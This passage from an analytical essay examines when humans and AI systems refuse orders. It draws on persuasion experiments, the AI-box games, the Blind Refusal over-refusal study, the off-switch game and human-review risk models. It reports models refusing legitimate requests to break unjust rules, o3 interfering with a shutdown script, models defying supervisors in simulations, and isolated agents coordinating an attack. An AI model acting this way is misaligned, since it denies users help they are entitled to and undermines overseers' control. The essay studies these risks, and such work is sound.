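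Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to protect them much less than warning them that the AI may be trying to get something from them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 94.6% of people who saw a label believed it, but the messages persuaded them as much as they persuaded the other participants. Other findings are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) offers one way to reconcile these results. Its review of earlier work concludes that disclosure changes how people rate AI content more readily than what they select or share. A label also identifies the author as an AI without raising the possibility that it has a motive, as the warning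 does.

Training people to resist persuasion can also lead them to refuse legitimate requests. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people role-play a language model being trained. Afterwards AI persuaded them less often, but this was equally true of legitimate and manipulative appeals. In signal detection terms, the exercise made people stricter but no better at telling the two apart. If persuasion mainly makes people lenient, as the quiz suggests, this kind of training could offset some of the damage, but people in an organisation would also refuse more good requests. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warning, but they did not test whether warned people also resisted sound advice.

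Existing knowledge gives some protection against AI's greater persuasiveness. In the comparison with human experts, AI's advantage was 5.4 points among more knowledgeable people and 7.0 among the rest. But these were members of the public with opinions about policy, and their knowledge is a poor proxy for that of an engineer who has run the same system for ten years.

People can also recover after being persuaded. When Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory dropped below its starting point. Even without a correction, most of the effect fades. In the study of 76,977 people, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could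 no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Fading matters in an election campaign, where people have time to change their minds back, but it would not help an engineer who had already agreed to switch off a log.

### The AI-box games

People feared that an AI could talk its way past a human guard long before these experiments. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing a game to test whether it could. One player, the Gatekeeper, guards an imaginary computer that holds an AI, and the other plays the AI and asks to be released. They communicate only by text, usually for two hours. The Gatekeeper must keep talking and wins by not letting the AI out. The AI player can't win by tricking the Gatekeeper into releasing the AI unknowingly, and may not offer real bribes. In his rules, Yudkowsky describes the claim being tested as "a transhuman can take over a human mind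 through a text-only terminal".

Yudkowsky won three of his five games, according to *AI-Box Experiment*, a short online history. *AI-box experiment*, a critical wiki article, quotes his account of the last three, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He said he won one, lost two and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Others played the game later. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported two wins, one as the Gatekeeper and one as the AI, and proposed changes to Yudkowsky's rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an anonymous player's account.

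The AI players' wins are striking because a Gatekeeper knows exactly what the other player wants and needs only to keep saying no. But they are weak evidence about how often people give in. Yudkowsky's rules forbid either player to reveal what happened unless both agree, so outsiders can't tell whether a Gatekeeper gave in because of an argument, distress or a wish to make the game interesting. The players were also volunteers. Someone who volunteers to guard an imaginary AI is probably curious about losing, and people whose games were dull or failed have less reason to write about them. Even if the five games were a fair sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

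The game also removes a real guard's best defences. A reader's comment under *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account by an AI player who lost, notes that someone dealing with an actual AI could think about its arguments overnight and ask other people. On the other hand, a human played the AI, and Yudkowsky's claim was about something far more capable. At most, the games make it plausible that words alone can sometimes persuade a forewarned person to do what they had resolved not to do.

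### From opinions to approvals

Persuading an official to approve a forbidden action means getting them to act, which seems to work differently from changing their mind. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the fact-heavy style was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. The change in behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the change in opinion among those who did not.

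These results suggest that the risk to an approval step depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who thinks a request is dangerous resembles the unsympathetic participants, whom AI could influence but seldom persuaded to act. One who wants the work finished and sees the rule as a nuisance, like the engineer with customers waiting, is closer to the sympathetic participants.

Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus also breaks no rule and puts nobody's job at risk. The same average shift in willingness can have very different results depending on how willing people were to begin with. Suppose reviewers approve a request when their willingness passes 50 on a 100-point scale, and a persuader adds 14 points to everyone's score. If willingness is normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15, approvals rise from about 9% to 34%. If a clear prohibition has lowered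 the mean to 10, with a standard deviation of 10, approvals rise from almost none to about 0.5%. These figures are invented, and a real persuader might shift a trained reviewer by more or less than 14 points.

The experiments probably exaggerate the danger in one respect, because participants had few ways to check what they read. Liu and colleagues did not let quiz takers search the web, whereas Demir could run the suspicious code himself. A company can also require a second signature or a day's delay.

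The experiments may understate AI's persuasiveness in other respects. Participants talked for only minutes with an AI they had no history with. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people often respond more strongly to messages from those they already know, and their results don't measure how persuasive an AI could be after months of useful work with the same person. The tests of tailored messages used little more than a person's stated opinions and basic demographic details. A system with access to an engineer's messages and past decisions could infer which explanations that engineer never checks and which days are busiest. It could also give reliable advice for a year before making the one request that depended on a lie, which would avoid the mistake that lost Claude its advantage in the quiz.

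## Whether AI systems can refuse orders themselves

Scharre remarked that an autonomous system in Petrov's position would have done "whatever it was programmed to do", but designers choose whether that programming allows refusal. Some leave refusal out because they want a machine that carries out every order. Others have tried to build it in. Language models already refuse requests every day, though studies from 2026 suggest that they often refuse the wrong ones.

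### Why designers leave refusal out

A threat of nuclear retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy expects someone to carry it out, so armed forces train launch crews to obey. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. Replacing launch crews with machines seems to secure obedience without such questions.

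Deterrence may need less certainty than this suggests. An attack is not worthwhile if the loss from retaliation, multiplied by the chance of retaliation, is greater than what the attacker hopes to gain. If the loss would be 20 times the gain, any chance above 5% is enough to deter a rational attacker, and the chance would still be far above that if crews refused one launch order in five. Certainty matters more when the threatened loss is small, or when the attacker expects to destroy most of the weapons first.

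The Soviet leadership feared an attack that would kill the people who could order a response, so it built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". Blair (1993) wrote in an American newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off. He described a Soviet exercise of the system on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual.

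In most later accounts, people carry out the last step. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes the system based on interviews with former Soviet officers. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected any, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it received no order to halt within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, it passed the authority to launch to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

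Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three officers were in the bunker when Perimeter went on duty in 1985. According to Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, the person deciding would have been many ranks below Petrov. Some former officials told interviewers that the Soviet Union never put a dead hand into service. Horowitz and colleagues think it is unclear whether these officials meant Perimeter or a fully automatic version. If they meant a fully automatic version, the accounts mostly agree.

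Perimeter was an odd arrangement for Moscow. Blair (2014) writes that American presidents gave senior and mid-grade commanders conditional authority to launch, while Soviet leaders abhorred the idea of delegating it in advance. Yet on the common account, Perimeter would have delegated the decision to much more junior officers once their leaders were probably dead.

Those officers could have refused, but they would have had little basis for judging the order mistaken. Their evidence of an attack would have been better than Petrov's, because the sunlight on clouds that caused his false alarm could not have shaken the ground. They also had nobody to telephone. By then the threat of retaliation would already have failed to deter an attack, so an officer might reasonably have refused even a genuine order, seeing no purpose in killing millions more people.

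Former Soviet officers explained that Perimeter was meant to calm their own leaders. A leader who trusts the system to strike back later has less reason to fire at once on an ambiguous warning. Its main purpose was probably not to frighten the Americans, since the Soviet Union kept it secret from them. If the officers are right, automating the lower part of the chain of command gave leaders more time to question a warning.

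A government could instead announce that its retaliation is automatic, to commit itself to retaliating. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. The other driver cannot see that the wheel is gone, just as an enemy cannot easily be shown what software will do. The government would lose the ability to reconsider and might gain no credibility.

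### Models that refuse to help break bad rules

Unlike Perimeter's sensors, today's language models are trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether the models can also tell a rule that deserves obedience from one that doesn't, using 1,290 short requests for help in breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair. In the others, the people who made the rule had no right to make it, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One user was a journalist trying to get round an authoritarian government's censorship.

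A language model wrote the requests, and automated checks removed those in which a reasonable person could have defended the rule. The researchers sent the rest to 18 model versions from seven families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and had another model sort the answers. An answer counted as a refusal if it gave the user no practical help with breaking the rule, even if it was sympathetic and suggested a lawyer.

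The models refused 75.4% of the requests to break bad rules. More than half of these requests called for knowledge that other people could use to do harm, such as how to defeat a security system. This does not fully explain the result, because the models still refused 59.6% of the other requests. They helped somewhat more often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9% of cases) than when a fair rule merely had a justified exception (22.7%).

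The last two columns below again show the results of an approximate signal detection calculation that is not the researchers' own. A hit is refusing to help break a fair rule, and a false alarm is refusing to help break a bad one.

| | Refused, fair rule | Refused, bad rule | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*; lower is readier to refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, all cases | 95.8% | 75.4% | 1.0 | −1.2 |
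| All models, no dangerous knowledge needed | 92.9% | 59.6% | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Grok-4 (xAI), all cases | 66.5% | 42.0% | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The models could tell fair rules from bad ones to some extent, but they refused so readily that this ability rarely helped the user. Grok-4 was much more lenient but no better at judging rules, since it also helped with a third of the requests to break fair ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests to break bad rules, and letting them reason before answering made no difference. Claude and Gemini did best overall, though no model both helped often with breaking bad rules and helped rarely with breaking fair ones.

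A model's stated judgment of an act is a poor predictor of what it will do. The grading model classified 57.5% of answers in the bad-rule cases as considering whether the rule should be obeyed. Human reviewers thought the grader too generous, so the true share is probably lower. Many answers raised a serious doubt about the rule but still declined to help. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 could likewise state that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out.

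The refusals in the study also differ from those at My Lai, where Robert Maples refused a lieutenant's order. The models refused people with less power who wanted to get round a rule, so most of their refusals helped whoever had made the rule. Only 47 of the 1,290 cases involved a military command, and in those the model was advising someone under orders, not receiving an order itself.

Pattison and colleagues did not measure how often people would have helped with the same requests. A cautious friend might also suggest a lawyer, and a model that reads one message from a stranger cannot check the story. But the injustice in each case was meant to be obvious from the message, so the results still give reason to doubt that a model trained to refuse has learned to judge authority.

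### Models under pressure from superiors, peers and clients

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) came closer to testing how a model treats a superior. Wang had models play a senior associate in an audit firm who must estimate one figure in a company's accounts, such as the money to set aside for customers who will never pay. In one case the company had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After the model gave its estimate, Wang sent it a message saying that someone thought the figure was too high or too low, without giving any reason or evidence. Wang ran 9,050 of these challenges across 12 model settings, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models.

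Under auditing standards, an unsupported opinion from the client should not change the auditor's judgment. A challenge from inside the firm should be considered, but it is not evidence about the accounts. When the client's chief financial officer pushed for the company's own figure, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and all the GPT-6 settings never lowered the estimate, though the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials.

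The models resisted challenges from colleagues less well. A challenge from the partner in charge of the audit moved the average estimate significantly in 9 of the 12 settings. Challenges from a colleague of equal rank and from a reviewer at another firm, who had no authority over the model, each did so in 7. On a scale where 0 is the company's figure and 100 is the audit team's, the partner's challenge moved GPT-6 Astra's estimate about 1 point more than a neutral request to confirm it did. The difference was 24 points for Sonnet and 67 for one version of Google's Gemma. The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only towards the more cautious figure, whereas Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma could be moved in both directions.

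The models changed their estimates less when the partner's message hinted at a promotion, or the client's message hinted at a job, than when there was no such hint, and they described the hint as a threat to their independence. In earlier experiments, by contrast, pressure from a superior made human auditors more willing to sign off on a misstated balance.

Wang concludes that the models distinguished people with a stake in the outcome from people without one. That is a sensible distinction for a reviewer to make, but the models could base it only on the label in the message. A dishonest finance officer who managed to write as the partner would have got much further with some of them. Forged papers might have worked even better. Before anyone challenged it, Astra's estimate was 100 when it had only the company's explanation and averaged 30 when it also had three supporting documents. The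 documents in the experiment were genuine, so Astra was right to lower its estimate, but it would have done the same for convincing fakes.

Two other studies disagree about whether rank matters. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) assigned six models unequal roles, such as head teacher and teacher, and had one ask the other for something unsafe. The models complied with 5.2% to 8.1% of requests from the junior role and 7.4% to 11.5% of those from the senior one. The gap was small but appeared in every model. Seniority also made a speaker more persuasive on ordinary subjects. The compliance rates are far below Milgram's 65%, but the comparison means little because the requests included things like telling a dirty joke.

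YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, found that AI models did not withhold objections to a policy significantly more often when it came from a chief executive than when they faced only mild peer pressure. Each of the 100 scenarios put 20 copies of a model into a discussion of a policy, such as a full return to the office. YS gave 16 of them a private objection and told them that others seemed to be in favour. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of these objectors did not voice their objection in the group. Authority may have made little difference partly because the objectors were also told to fit in, which left so few open dissenters that a stronger authority could hardly reduce their number. Without that instruction and the hint about the majority, 52% to 92% still withheld their objections.

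YS then inserted a message from someone who openly objected and asked whether anyone else felt the same. The message won the group over in at most about a quarter of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and never for Kimi-K2.7. In Milgram's experiment, two rebels got 36 of 40 people to stop. The studies differ in almost every respect, including the stakes, but nothing in these results suggests that one dissenting model would lead the others to dissent.

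All of these experiments asked models to play a role, so they may partly measure what models have learned about how auditors or teachers behave. This problem is clearest in a 2023 experiment, cited in *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), that had GPT models imitate the volunteers in Milgram's study. The models gave escalating shocks, but an accurate imitation of those volunteers would do the same.

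### Proposals to build refusal in

Researchers were trying to make machines refuse orders well before language models became common. In a 2015 demonstration by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, a small robot on a table refused to walk forward because there was no support beyond the edge. When the experimenter promised to catch it, it walked. Both decisions were reasonable, but the robot accepted the promise without checking it, so someone could have made it walk off the table by lying.

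Alexandra Coman and David Aha later used the name "rebel agents" for AI systems that can refuse goals or plans. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) argue for such systems on the practical grounds that carrying out an order may do harm that nobody could foresee when giving it. They want the system to explain its refusals, and they sketch a design with two levels. One level ranks possible actions using patterns from its training data, and the other checks them against written norms and can veto them. People could then read and dispute the norms, which is much harder with patterns learned from data.

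Yehia and colleagues built a more detailed version for simulated pedestrians and drivers. Each agent scores its situation from 1 to 100 on several scales, including how risky and how useful it would be to break a traffic rule. A separate score measures how legitimate the violation would be, based on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible and whether a lawful alternative exists. If that score is below the agent's threshold, the agent must obey the rule, however useful breaking it would be. An agent may therefore cross against a red light to escape a fire but may not take someone's bicycle on the way.

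The design also makes agents follow a traffic officer even when the legitimacy score is high. That is sensible at a junction, where an officer may know about danger round the corner, but it would provide no protection against an illegitimate order from the officer.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should serve the people they work for but refuse to take illegal actions. They fear an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its employer whatever the employer asks. Older proposals would have had programmers translate a few laws into code, but O'Keefe and his co-authors expect capable models to read statutes as lawyers do. They would also place legal duties on the agents themselves, as the law already does with companies.

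Using the law as the standard lets courts check a machine's interpretation and prevents AI companies from imposing their own morality. A law-following agent would refuse orders like those given at My Lai, but it would be less of a safeguard in a coup, because many of the plotters' orders look lawful. It would also refuse to help the journalist in *Blind Refusal* if the censorship law were formally valid.

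Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power needs. Its constitution for Claude therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Such refusals would restore the obstacle that stopped the plotters in Moscow, even if AI had replaced the human workforce.

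The passage describes what the company wants, but training may not produce it. *Blind Refusal* offers mixed evidence. Claude was among the better models at considering whether a rule was legitimate, but the models as a group still usually sided with the rule. Someone seizing power could also keep the question of legitimacy from arising by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. A model asked to draw up a duty roster for bridge guards knows even less about the wider operation than a conscript, who can at least see what is happening around him. If one company's model refuses, the person can also try another company's.

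### Refusing to act and refusing to stop

An AI system allowed to refuse orders on its own judgment may also refuse an order to stop. This objection is serious because developers most need to correct a system when its judgment is wrong, and that bad judgment will often lead it to reject the correction as a mistake.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses when a machine would have reason to accept correction. As an invented example, suppose an action will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and the machine thinks each equally likely. Acting on its own has an expected value of 0. Letting a person who judges correctly 80% of the time decide whether to go ahead has an expected value of 3, so the machine does better to defer. If the machine is instead 90% sure that the action is good, it expects a value of 8 from acting and only 7 from deferring,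 so it has a reason to prevent the person from interfering. The danger is that it has the same reason even when its confidence is mistaken.

There is some evidence of AI models overriding people who tell them to stop. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations from 2025 in which some of 12 models carried out nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. The same year, Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, although its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Both results concern older models in artificial settings, but they are enough to show that models that disobey have no built-in tendency to refuse only mistaken or illegitimate orders.

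The usual proposal is to let a machine refuse to take part in an action, but never to let it override other people's decisions or resist being stopped. Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this approach. Claude may object and refuse to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authority, it should stop helping and become passive, but it still should not resist being switched off.

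When Xu Qinxian refused an order in 1989, his superiors replaced him. Someone who controls a model's training could replace every copy that refuses with one that obeys, all at once. The refusal would delay the order only for as long as retraining takes, unless company staff, a regulator or a court intervened in that time. Letting the model resist retraining would make its refusal last longer, but it would also protect a model whose values had gone wrong, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from outside whether a model's values are sound.

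The distinction between acting and stopping is also less clear than it sounds. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. And when the task is itself a correction, such as deleting a faulty model or helping to retrain one, an AI system that declines to take part obstructs the correction. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping the shutdown mechanism outside the system, so that it works without the system's cooperation.

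### A thousand copies of one judgment

Copies of one model share their training, so they may all make the same mistake. Suppose each soldier and each copy would recognise an illegitimate order 90% of the time. A majority of a thousand soldiers who judge independently will practically never be wrong, but if the copies all judge alike, they will all be wrong one time in ten.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how many independent judgments a correlated group is equivalent to with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the size of the group and *ρ* is the average correlation between any two members' judgments. A thousand copies are equivalent to about ten independent judges at a correlation of 0.1, and to two at 0.5. The judgments of soldiers who trained together and heard the same rumours are correlated too, so a thousand soldiers are also equivalent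 to fewer than a thousand independent judges.

No study has measured this correlation for refusals, but some results suggest that it can be high. In YS's experiment, most of the objecting copies of Kimi-K2.7 failed to object in every one of the 100 scenarios. Those copies could read one another's remarks, so peer pressure may be part of the reason. In Wang's study, where each trial ran separately, one version of Gemma gave way every time the client's finance officer asked for a more cautious figure. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that copies of a model make highly correlated choices and that consistent mistakes compound.

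Refusal is also easier to test when every copy of a model is the same. An army cannot find out before a crisis which of its officers will refuse, but a developer can give one model thousands of trial orders and learn something about every copy. The developer can then correct any fault it finds in all of them. This works only if the model behaves the same way in a real crisis as in a test, and Anthropic's newer models often suspected that AISI's scenarios were tests.

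Another reply is to make the copies of a model differ. Yehia and colleagues give each simulated agent its own threshold for breaking a rule, derived from a description of its personality, so the agents decide differently in borderline cases. This does not help if the underlying model misjudges legitimacy, because every agent then compares its threshold with the same wrong score. Buying models from several suppliers, as Forethought's paper recommends, should help more. In *Blind Refusal*, the share of bad rules that models would help to break ranged from 7.7% to 58.0%, so models differ in how readily they refuse. These average rates don't show whether the models also make their mistakes in different cases.

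In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack might seem to show that agents decide for themselves.

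The participation figures don't show how many of the other 500 agents refused. An agent refused only if it learned of the attack, was able to join it and decided against it. The 500 also include any agent that finished its own task early or never opened a message about the attack, so the share of agents that declined could be anything from zero to about 42%. Nobody had ordered the attack, so any agent that did decline was refusing to follow its peers. To count the refusals, an investigator would need to trace which of the 500 had read about the attack while they could still have joined it, and what each did next.

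## What the cases share, and when a human check lowers the risk

People refused in some of these cases and complied in others, and their circumstances explain more of the difference than courage does. The table compares six of those circumstances. "Safe to do nothing" means that inaction would have harmed nobody, except possibly the person who refused.

| Case and result | Evidence the person could check | Time | Expertise | Ally | Safe to do nothing? | Anyone adapting the message? |
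|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962: Arkhipov helped calm the captain | A ship's signal lamp | Moments | High | Unclear | Uncertain | No |
| Milgram, 1963: 26 of 40 gave every shock | The learner's pounding | No deadline | None | None | Yes | A little |
| Hofling's nurses, 1966: 21 of 22 set out to give an overdose | The label | About ten minutes | None with this drug | None | Mostly | No |
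| My Lai, 1968: a few soldiers refused, others fired | The captives in front of them | Minutes | None needed | A few comrades | Yes | No |
| Rank and Jacobson's nurses, 1977: 2 of 18 were ready to give an overdose | The label and their own experience | Minutes | High | Colleagues | Mostly | No |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983: Petrov called the alarm false | Operators' view of the satellite picture | Minutes | High | The operators | Uncertain | No |
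| Beijing, 1989: Xu Qinxian objected, and the army replaced him | What he knew of the protests | About a day | High | None | Yes | Colleagues argued with him |
| Moscow, 1991: the chosen units did not attack | The building and the crowd | Hours | High | Other units, and Yeltsin | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Patriot battery, 2003: the crew shot down a Tornado | Almost nothing | About a minute | Limited | None in contact | They thought not | No |
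| Chinese ship, 2026: planners accepted a false report, and officials caught it late | The sources behind the report | Enough for a second look | Varied | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Software maintainer, 2026: rejected the harmful code | The code itself | No deadline | High | Demir | Yes | Yes |

No single factor in the table separates the people who refused from those who complied. Milgram's volunteers and Hofling's nurses had evidence they could check but no ally or relevant expertise, and most complied. Rank and Jacobson's nurses had both an ally and relevant expertise, and nearly all held back. The experiments deserve more weight than the famous cases because the researchers counted those who complied as well as those who refused.

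People who refused a mistaken order usually had evidence independent of the order or alarm, and time to examine it. The Patriot crew had neither. At My Lai and in Moscow, the soldiers could see for themselves what the order meant. Whether their refusal stopped anything depended on how many others also held back.

Time also matters in *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House study of 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which, it argues, states came close to using nuclear weapons. The study credits several of the good outcomes to "prudent judgment", a practical sense of how much one does not know, which it distinguishes from both training and gut feeling. It recommends giving decision-makers more time. In its account of the 1979 false alarm, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, held off for one minute on telling him that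 an attack had been confirmed, and that delay may have been crucial. Many procedures could allow a short delay without giving anyone a right to disobey.

Almost every entry in the last column of the table is "No". Only the AI agent of July 2026 kept changing its story to suit the people it was trying to convince. Xu's colleagues also argued with him, but the others who refused faced faulty equipment, a frightened captain or a blunt order.

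### What a deceiver would change

Petrov doubted the alarm because the computer reported only five missiles. A deceiver could have shown him five hundred, which would have removed his best reason for doubt. An officer who has learned that false alarms always show a handful of missiles will even take five hundred as proof of a real attack, so a rule of thumb that works well against malfunctions can make a person easier to fool. An attacker who knew how Petrov reasoned might also open a real attack with only five missiles, hoping he would dismiss them.

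Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, imagines a computer showing Russia's leaders a high-resolution map of an American attack in progress. He writes that they might believe it, whereas they could ask a human analyst how he reached his conclusion and challenge his data. He worried about systems that cannot explain themselves. Language models can now give fluent explanations, but this only partly resolves his worry, because a system that optimizes for approval can use its explanations to persuade.

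A deceiver could also exploit the factors in the table's other columns. It could invent a deadline, wait for a reviewer who does not know the system, or supply false allies, as the agent did with its second user. It could also claim that delay would hurt customers or patients, so that doing nothing no longer seems safe.

Lewis and colleagues include one faked warning. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had agreed on a telephone signal to warn of an imminent attack. The signal came in November 1962, after his arrest, and Gervase Cowell, the British officer handling him, correctly judged it to be fake. The callers had the right code, but the signal alone gave them no way to respond to Cowell's doubts. An AI system in a conversation, by contrast, can try a second explanation when the first one fails.

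The best defence is evidence that is hard for the persuader to fake. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, and allowed another, the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. They did not have to trust their hosts, because only a change to the warheads could have changed the reading. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody yet has a comparable measurement for detecting in advance that an AI system will do harm.

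A reviewer can still measure what a particular action does, as Demir did when he ran the code. Even that test can miss harmful behavior, because a program can be written to act harmlessly when it detects a test.

### Why near misses are a biased record

An incident counts as a near miss only if it ended well, so a list of near misses will make the people involved look reliable. Lewis and colleagues write that individual decisions, often against protocol, have "on several occasions saved the day". But they chose their cases partly to study human judgment. They left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, because deliberate manoeuvring seemed to have driven it more than misperception. That suits their purpose, but a list chosen this way can't show how often human judgment decides the outcome.

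They warn that their 13 incidents may be the complete set or "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg". Governments keep such events secret, and the countries that publish most, such as Britain and the United States, look more accident-prone than China or North Korea, about which outsiders know very little. In *Historical Case Study*, a chapter on estimating nuclear risk, Bennett adds that the people involved have reasons to hide near misses and occasionally to exaggerate them. Some operators may never have realised they nearly caused an accident. He concludes that the known cases can give only a lower bound on the number of close calls.

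Experts also disagree about how dangerous the known incidents were. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list 60 incidents, including the Second World War, but decline to rate how close each came to nuclear war. They contrast Lewis and colleagues, who think many came quite close, with Tertrais (2017), whose *"On The Brink"—Really?* argues that none has since 1945. The facts of a single incident can be just as uncertain. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, write that all four Soviet submarines sent to Cuba could launch a nuclear attack without central command, but one of the submarine captains flatly denied this.

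Even a complete and accurate list would prove little. If the 13 incidents were independent and each had a one-in-five chance of ending in a nuclear attack, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them did. With a one-in-twenty risk each time, that chance would have been 51%. The absence of an attack in all 13 is therefore consistent with a wide range of risks, and refusals are only one of the things that could have kept the risk down.

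Researchers sometimes get more out of the record by splitting the path to war into steps. Baum and colleagues describe a model by Martin Hellman of a war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. Hellman multiplied four numbers:

- the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis (0.06);
- the chance that one of them does (0.33);
- the chance that the crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon;
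- the chance that this leads to full-scale war.

He estimated the first two values roughly from history. Nobody has observed how often people fail to refuse at the other two steps, where a refusal would matter most, so he tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for each. The result is between about 0.02% and 0.5% a year, and the whole 25-fold range comes from those two steps.

Survival is another form of selection. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have left nobody to count them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a toy model. If a catastrophe had a chance *P* of happening and humans had a chance *Q* of surviving it, the chance that survivors find one in their past is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). With *P* at 50% and *Q* at 10%, that chance is only 9%, so survivors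 would greatly underestimate the danger from their own history. With *Q* at 90%, it is 47%, close to the true 50%.

Nuclear war is probably closer to the second example. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that the smoke from even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Billions of others would still be alive and could record how the war started.

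For people who approve the actions of AI agents, the bias is more ordinary and probably larger, because mistaken approvals are less likely to come to light. Suppose reviewers receive 100 harmful requests, reject 40 and approve 60. If 90% of the rejections become known but only 10% of the approvals do, the record will show 36 successes and 6 failures, and the reviewers will seem to catch 86% of harmful requests when they catch 40%.

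Bennett notes that airlines and anaesthetists have made their work much safer by studying accidents and near misses. They have enough of both to learn from, which historians of nuclear weapons do not. A company whose staff review thousands of requests is more like an airline in this respect. It could also plant harmless test requests that its reviewers ought to reject and count how many they approve.

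### When adding a person lowers the risk

A simple model helps to show which rates matter. Suppose an AI agent attempts a harmful action, and an automated check examines it first. Let *g* be the chance that the check passes the action. A person with a veto then refuses what the check has passed with chance *r*. If the check blocks the action instead, someone persuades a person with override power to release it with chance *q*. The chance that the harmful action goes ahead is:

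- *g* with the automated check alone;
- *g*(1 − *r*) with a person who has only a veto;
- *g*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *g*)*q* with a person who has both powers.

In this model, a veto cannot raise the risk. If the agent deceives the person every time, *r* falls to zero and the risk returns to *g*. A person with both powers lowers the risk only if they stop more than they release, which means *q* must be less than *gr* / (1 − *g*).

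The figures below are invented. In both columns, the person refuses half of the harmful actions the check passes (*r* = 0.5), and an agent can persuade the person to release 5% of those the check blocks (*q* = 0.05).

| | Strong automated check (*g* = 0.02) | Weak automated check (*g* = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the check alone | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Risk with a veto added | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Risk with a veto and an override added | 0.059 | 0.185 |
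| Highest *q* at which both powers together still help | About 0.01 | About 0.21 |

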